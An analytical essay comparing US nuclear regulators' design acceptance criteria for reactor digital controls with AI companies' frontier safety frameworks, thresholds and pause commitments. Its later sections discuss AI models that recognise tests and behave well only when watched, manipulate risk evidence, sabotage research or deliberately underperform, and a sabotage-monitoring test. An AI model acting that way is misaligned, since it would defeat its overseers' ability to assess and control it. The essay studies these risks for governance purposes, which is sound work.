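When the NRC grants an alternate approval, its staff has information on the architecture and on the requirements for the hardware, software and operator displays. At Fermi 3, nobody had written detailed software requirements when the NRC issued the license. Because the platform is already approved, the staff does not also have to evaluate unfamiliar processors. The staff may not have seen the detailed design, code or test results for the plant's own programs.

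The owner has to supervise that remaining work. It describes in a vendor oversight plan how it will check the vendor's design, testing, verification and quality assurance throughout the project. It must also commit to completing the development under its own quality program. NRC inspectors may then examine the vendor's work, the owner's supervision and the tests. If the vendor has to change the approved design, the owner may need another amendment.

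ISG-06 addresses one of the old objections to DAC. Reviewers can list matters for later inspection, but the list "cannot be relied upon or used as a safety basis" for approval. The commissioners had tried to set a similar limit on ITAAC in 1991. However, reviewers may still rely on the owner's oversight plan and commitments, which also concern future work. The NRC therefore still depends on future evidence, though less than before.

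### Waterford, Turkey Point and Limerick

Entergy used the alternate process at Waterford 3 in Louisiana for a fairly simple upgrade. In July 2020, it applied to replace the computers that calculate how close the fuel is to its thermal limits and signal a shutdown if the margin becomes too small. The old system was already digital, and its replacement, built on Westinghouse's Common Q computers, kept the existing safety algorithms. Westinghouse ran the factory test in July and August 2021 while NRC staff observed (Champagne and Harris, 2022, *WF3 Core Protection Calculator Project*). The NRC approved the change that August, after testing had begun, although the alternate process allowed it to give approval before testing.

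NRC inspectors examined Westinghouse's work while the license review was still open. In another inspection, the NRC checked whether Entergy was carrying out its oversight plan and confirmed that Westinghouse had performed the factory tests as the application described.

The staff's 2022 review of these early projects found that the actual schedules matched neither process. Vendors were programming during the second half of the license review, and owners were sending information late. An owner's audit report could arrive more than a month after the work it described, so the staff might read about a problem without knowing whether the vendor had already corrected it. The staff had expected the first applications to propose one-for-one replacements of old systems and to contain all the necessary information in a single submission. Owners were instead proposing major changes to control rooms,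 and the staff was considering whether it could approve some of them before the full simulator trials were complete.

Florida Power & Light applied in July 2022 for a larger upgrade at Turkey Point in Florida, covering the shutdown system, the system that starts emergency equipment, and the nuclear instruments. In June 2023, it asked the NRC to suspend the review because of problems obtaining materials. A year later, it told the NRC that it had decided not to proceed for the time being (*Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274*, 2024). The NRC never ruled on the design, so the project is not evidence for or against the design's safety.

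Other utilities were reluctant to be the first to use the alternate process for a reactor protection system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributed this to the regulatory and financial risks they saw in going first with such a critical system. Constellation Energy went first at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling water reactors, with support from the US Department of Energy. The project costs $167 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*.

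Constellation wanted to combine Limerick's reactor shutdown, steam-supply isolation and emergency cooling controls in one digital protection system. In announcing its approval, the NRC (2026) described Limerick as the first operating plant it had authorized to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Combining the systems reduces equipment, but one software error could then affect functions that used to depend on separate hardware.

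The review took much longer than planned. Constellation applied in September 2022, and in May 2023 it reported that further refinements had delayed the final design. The NRC moved its target date from March to October 2024 because information was late, and approved the amendments on January 2, 2026. The staff had envisaged a single complete submission, but the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplementary letters from the company, one of which replaced the whole application after the company had mistakenly disclosed proprietary information.

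By then, Westinghouse had written much of the software and begun validating it. NRC inspectors visited its offices in Warrendale, Pennsylvania, during four separate weeks in 2025, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201* (2026). They watched tests of the system's logic, response times and behavior in abnormal conditions. They also traced several properties, including processor load limits and communication independence, from Constellation's application through the requirements and software design to the test procedures.

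This inspection provided more information about the product than the process criteria for Fermi 3's software did. The inspectors found no violations and closed two findings from 2024. One was that Westinghouse had not shown that a supplier met its purchasing requirements. The other was that Westinghouse had closed internal problem reports without adequately recording how it resolved them. However, the inspectors worked from samples, and only part of the validation was complete.

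The two completed reviews, at Waterford and Limerick, used the alternate process, but neither showed how well it works when the NRC approves a protection system well before anyone can run the software.

### What inspectors still check

NRC inspections still follow the software life cycle. The agency's *Inspection of Digital Instrumentation and Control (DI&C) System/Software Design*, which took effect in March 2025, covers facilities that do not generate power, such as research reactors and plants that produce medical isotopes. It bases acceptance on the same three kinds of evidence as the traditional process for power reactors.

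The procedure estimates 80 to 160 hours of inspection per facility, not counting preparation. This is two to four weeks of one inspector's time, so inspectors examine samples. They are also supposed to concentrate on design properties, including redundancy, independence, predictable shutdown functions and the absence of unnecessary features. The planning guidance still refers to a "DAC envelope", which excludes the plans for operation, maintenance and training. The phrase is probably left over from the procedure the staff developed for DAC.

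For the 2025 visits to Westinghouse, the inspectors used other procedures, including one from April 2024 on quality assurance for nuclear software. Inspectors therefore still spend much of their time on process, but the license review now gives them a more definite design to check the work against.

### Leaving a problem open by name

In the NuScale review, the NRC used a different approach for questions it could not settle. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020), the staff supported certification but proposed that it not be final on three matters: the design of a shield wall, possible leakage from the containment through the equipment that monitors combustible gas, and whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact and leak-tight. The staff expected a future license applicant to supply more information on them.

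None of the exclusions concerned digital controls, but the method could apply to them. If the staff were satisfied with a protection system except for a two-way data link between channels, it could approve the rest and state that it had reached no conclusion about the link. A utility would then have to resolve the issue in its license application, where the staff could review the link and opponents could contest it.

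The NRC can approve a design without excluding every unfinished item. In July 2020, the ACRS supported NuScale's approval but noted that several potentially important matters were incomplete, including tests of the emergency cooling valves and an updated risk assessment, and asked to review them later. The NRC still has to judge which gaps prevent a conclusion and which only need confirmation.

British regulators left questions about digital controls open when they assessed the EPR, a large pressurized water reactor designed by the French companies Areva and EDF. In 2009, they and their counterparts in France and Finland jointly raised concerns about how closely the reactor's control and safety systems were connected. The companies agreed to changes, including a backup safety system that did not use computers. In December 2011, the British regulators gave the design interim acceptance with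 31 unresolved issues, several of them about instrumentation and control. They published the issues and the companies' plans for resolving them, and gave final acceptance a year later.

The interim acceptance showed the companies that the regulators were largely satisfied, but it did not allow anyone to start building the safety-related parts of the reactor's central buildings. Britain's design assessment is voluntary and has no direct equivalent of a US certification rule, so the regulators could more easily give a provisional answer. The interim acceptance also left the designers to resolve the open questions, whereas an exclusion in a US certification can leave them to a utility that may not apply for years.

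### What has the regulator concluded on the day of approval?

The practical difference between these methods and DAC lies in how much the regulator claims to know when it approves the design:

| Method | Conclusion on the day of approval | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | Any design that meets the criteria will be safe | Which design the owner will produce |
| Review against design principles | The architecture has the necessary safety properties | Whether the detailed design and code preserve them |
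| Alternate review of an upgrade | The system design meets the regulations, and the arrangements for finishing it are adequate | Whether the vendor and owner will carry them out well |
| Exclusion | The rest of the design is acceptable, with no conclusion on the named problem | How a later applicant will solve the problem |
| British interim acceptance | The design is largely acceptable, but the listed issues need resolution | Whether the designers can resolve them |

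Design acceptance criteria require the regulator's staff to reach the broadest conclusion from the least design information. An architecture review supports a narrower conclusion, based on evidence they can examine at the time. With an exclusion, the regulator does not have to predict how someone will solve the problem, but the applicant gets less certainty. Exclusions are therefore a poor choice for a large part of a protection system, because a vendor would gain little from a certification that left the most contentious safety questions open.

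The alternate process comes closest to DAC. On January 2, 2026, the NRC found reasonable assurance that Constellation could carry out the Limerick upgrade without endangering the public. The company had not finished testing whether critical hardware would withstand earthquakes, the plant environment and electromagnetic interference. The NRC added a license condition requiring Constellation to finish these tests before it restarts the reactor after the installation outage.

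To satisfy the condition, Constellation must document that the tests and analyses succeeded. The NRC can inspect the results, but it does not have to make a new finding before startup. Other commitments about finishing an upgrade are not legally binding unless the NRC makes them license conditions. DAC are binding from the start, and a new reactor cannot operate until the NRC finds that the owner has met them. Compared with DAC, the alternate process gives the NRC much more of the design before approval but a weaker formal check on the finished system.

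## What does the practice show about release criteria for future AI systems?

AI developers also write conditions for systems that nobody has built yet. They publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards or evidence a developer requires before it trains or releases more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

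In most of these policies, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. In the stricter ones, it also promises to hold the model back until those safeguards are in place. DAC were similar in that they let a company go ahead because it would face checks later. This comparison is an inference from the two records, and the developers don't make it in their policies.

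### The case for promising early

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, expected such promises to change what a company's staff worked on. A company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections has a strong reason to get those protections ready. Even a promise the company could break gives it this reason, as long as breaking it would be embarrassing. A conditional promise is also easier to agree on than a general pause. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help people make biological weapons can accept the condition, because it requires little unless the ability appears.

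After two and a half years with such a policy, Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results. The policy had pushed the company to develop classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had done little to persuade governments or other companies to act, partly because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. This is a company's assessment of itself, though including the failures makes it more credible.

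Critics have found gaps in the promises. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's policy covers only dangers that are specific, measurable and already identified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another analysis of the same revision, argues that the policy isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The ACRS had a similar complaint about the failure analysis that an owner only had to report as successful.

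### Precise triggers and vaguer safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four capability thresholds. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes stricter rules for its own research.

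Clauses from these documents fall into three groups:

| Type | Clause | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured property | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research | Anthropic |
| Measured property | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Google |
| Measured property | The company's own testers find more ways around its safeguards than outsiders who are paid for each discovery | Anthropic |
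| Process or report | The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Anthropic |
| Process or report | Before an outside release, an internal body reviews a written safety case and finds the remaining risk acceptable | Google |
| Process or report | Staff pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false | OpenAI |
| Defined later | The company may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches the capability level | Google |
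| Defined later | Developers make a "strong argument" against catastrophic sabotage, with no fixed test of its strength | Anthropic |
| Defined later | The company will revise its framework to reflect the capabilities of future models | OpenAI |

The top two entries in the table measure danger, so they help a developer decide when it needs stronger safeguards but not whether those safeguards are good enough. In the piping criteria for reactors, by contrast, the stress limit showed whether the pipe was acceptable. Of the measured properties in the table, only the comparison between Anthropic's testers and outsiders concerns how well a safeguard works.

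Google's security levels are less exact than they look. The company uses a scale from the research organization RAND and recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. But it adopts the scale's goals without its list of concrete measures. A model can also pass if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches what other developers use for similar models.

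Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and Google gives a similar reason. James Taylor made the same argument from changing technology for DAC in 1992. It is more convincing for AI because nobody can test a safeguard against abilities that no model has, whereas Toshiba and Hitachi could build a digital protection system in the 1990s. Even so, a developer can set some limits in advance, such as the share of attacks that a monitoring system is allowed to miss, without knowing how the system will work.

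The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers to write conditions in advance but lets them choose most of the content. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law on frontier AI.

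### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and the changelog records how the conditions changed as more capable models arrived. The policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 applied to the models of the time, and level 3 to models that could, for example, seriously help someone make biological weapons.

| Version | What changed for future models |
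|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, left level 4 and above largely undefined, and promised to pause if the next level's safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far from the thresholds |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added thresholds, and dropped a promise to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below |
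| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the unilateral promise to pause with company plans, public goals and recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research twice and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons once |

The 2023 version contained some numbers, including a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic removed the buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. That was a fair reason, since nobody had a rule for how a model's test scores relate to the harm it could do. Engineers do know how stress relates to cracking, so the steam dryer at Fermi 3 can have a safety factor of 2.

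The change in May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. But the company narrowed the standard the same month it first put the level 3 safeguards into effect. It also didn't need any outside body to agree, whereas Southern Nuclear had to ask the NRC before rewording a criterion at Vogtle.

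The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter alone.

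Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
- **Politics:** Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety.
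- **Cost and feasibility:** Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND had described its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

These reasons reflected a concern that if one careful developer paused while its competitors continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also considered defining the missing levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Harold Lewis had worried about the same temptation to make compliance easy when the NRC staff negotiated its criteria with reactor vendors.

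In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some critics recalled that its employees had routinely presented it as a binding promise. Karnofsky supported the change. He thought specific commitments had been the wrong strategy and that public goals would lead to more achievable and more useful safety work.

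Both sides have a point. A company may organize its work better around a goal it can reach than around a promise it expects to break. But the promise was valuable as assurance to outsiders only if it still held when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested at the higher levels.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic often won't have the information about competitors that these conditions require.

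### One threshold from promise to crossing

The threshold for automated AI research has the most complete history. A model that crosses it could help build its successors faster than people can assess them. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for models that could automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

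Under the current wording, Anthropic crosses the threshold in either of two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or it could observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient:

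normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

This definition is much more exact than anything in the software criteria for Fermi 3, but the company still found it hard to apply. In July 2026, it had to decide whether a speedup from AI tools would count if other factors slowed research down and left the overall pace unchanged, and it decided that it would not.

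In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean roughly a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to give that difference much weight.

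The conclusion changed within weeks. Zinner compared the documents that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. In the November 2 version, the company said it might "imminently" meet the threshold and that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterward. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

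Using forecasts was sensible, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

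Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports. On November 10, the company was still working out the implications. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced further steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

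The policy's plan for this threshold required neither step, so Anthropic held back after giving up its promise to do so. This weakens the criticism that the February change made a pause unlikely. It also means the company chose the length of the delay and can choose when to end it.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Anyone with access to the company's records could check that it waited, but the wait does not show that the model is safe, just as a record that engineers followed their software plans does not show that the software is good.

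### Reports, deadlines and judges

DAC for software were often judged by whether a report existed and contained the required conclusion. Anthropic's goal of outperforming outside testers shows how a developer can do better. The company would still judge the goal through its own report, but the report had to compare the jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) found by its internal method with those found by participants in its public reward program, so it could have shown that the internal method was worse. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. The remaining weakness is that Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result.

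Other clauses are closer to the Fermi 3 software criteria. About once a year, Anthropic will pay an outside organization to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so a company could pass with a badly reasoned risk report as long as it published the report on time and sent it to the right people.

The reactor record also suggests that developers will put off meeting difficult conditions until doing so is expensive. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 partly supports this. On August 7, the company concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the level for the gravest harm under its policy. By then it was rewriting the security rules for its research computers after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring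 on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. The new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Many tasks involving Astra stayed suspended until they met the new rules. Schedule pressure therefore doesn't always prevent a pause, at least after a serious incident. Interrupting training may also be easier than stopping work on a nearly finished reactor.

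AI developers, unlike reactor owners, face pressure to match competitors' weaker safeguards. A reactor owner cannot ask the NRC to accept a weaker protection system because another utility has one. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Google may also consider that other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Each company can reasonably argue that its own model adds little risk, even as the total risk from all of them keeps rising. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, and to get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if it relies heavily on such an argument.

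Who judges the evidence matters most where the standard is vague. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Google, an "appropriate governance function" decides, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. OpenAI bases release approvals on internal reports about capabilities and safeguards, according to The Decoder. All three companies thus write the condition, gather the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. A reactor owner also gathers the evidence, but the NRC decides whether the acceptance criteria have been met before the owner can load fuel.

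Outside reviewers have gained access but no authority over releases. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic and disclose that the company had removed information, but it couldn't delay a model. Anthropic also plans to give several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would help with a problem the ACRS identified, because people who know the system well are better at finding what a report leaves out.

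Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. He believes that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, but agrees with him that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new laws. In the EU, the AI Act already lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release one.

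### Where reactors are a poor guide

A protection system has a narrow job, so engineers can list the accidents it must respond to, the readings it will receive and the time it has to act. The off-scale water level in the Fermi 3 example was dangerous because it made the system fail at a known task. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable specification. Users give it tasks that nobody listed, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training.

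Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limits of its safety argument the possibility that a model's relevant abilities change suddenly as it grows, and that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Unlike a reactor protection system, an AI model might behave well only because it notices it is being tested, so even a direct test of the finished product can mislead. The company's policy also warns that highly capable models may do much of the research behind a risk assessment, in which case the developer has to consider whether they manipulated the evidence.

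The central claim behind DAC is almost impossible to defend for AI. Nobody can be sure that every future model that passes a fixed set of tests will be safe, because a new model may have an ability that the tests don't cover.

However, AI developers don't need such a strong claim. The NRC had to reach its conclusion before the software existed, but a developer decides on a release with a finished model to test. Evaluators can run the model thousands of times, change the safeguards and try again, at far less cost than rebuilding part of a plant. An advance condition only has to specify what evidence the developer will need and what happens if it is missing. In this respect, a good AI condition would be more like the NRC's open exclusion of unresolved problems than like DAC.

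The main check is also less useful at a model's release than at a reactor's fuel load, because a reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, while an unreleased model can cause harm inside the company that trains it. OpenAI tightened its rules because training and testing were themselves becoming dangerous. In its policy, Anthropic identifies heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely early setting for sabotage, since a model there could influence how the company trains its successors. Google requires a review before high-risk internal use but not before further development. Conditions that apply only to public release would miss much of this danger.

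### One clause rewritten

Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer whose models are widely trusted with sensitive work should make a strong argument that those models will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. This recommendation addresses the right danger but doesn't specify a test, who judges the argument, or a deadline. The version below illustrates, with invented numbers, how experience with reactor certification might change it.

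> Before a developer lets a new model do AI research without a person approving each step, evaluators from an independent public body test the model together with the monitoring system it will run under. They must find that (1) when they direct the model to sabotage 300 research tasks, which they choose and keep secret, the monitoring system flags every attempt before the damage becomes irreversible; (2) the developer has listed each important ability that its earlier risk assessment missed and corrected the assessment; and (3) the developer has named each safety question that the evidence cannot settle and denied the model any access that would be safe only if the answer were favorable. If the developer changed these conditions after training began, the model must meet both the old and the new wording. The model may not start the work until the evaluators publish their findings, and it must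 stop for new tests if anyone discovers another important ability.

To pass the sabotage test, the monitoring system must catch all 300 attempts; a report that someone ran a test is not enough. A system that missed 1 percent of attempts on average would have about a 5 percent chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). One that missed only one attempt in 1,000 would pass about 74 percent of the time, so the test would sometimes reject a fairly good system. The developer could then improve the system and retest it on 300 new tasks.

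The list of new abilities deals with a problem that rarely arose with reactor criteria. The rule on changed wording would let a developer correct a bad condition but not avoid it shortly before a deadline. Because the check comes before internal use, the developer would learn of a failure before it had planned its research around the model.

The sabotage test could still be falsely reassuring. A model following the evaluators' orders may be less inventive than one pursuing its own goal, or may deliberately perform badly. The evaluators would have to add sabotage attempts designed by skilled people and check that the model was trying. They would also need legal authority to keep the model from starting work. If the clause were only a voluntary policy, the developer could replace the evaluators or withdraw the condition.
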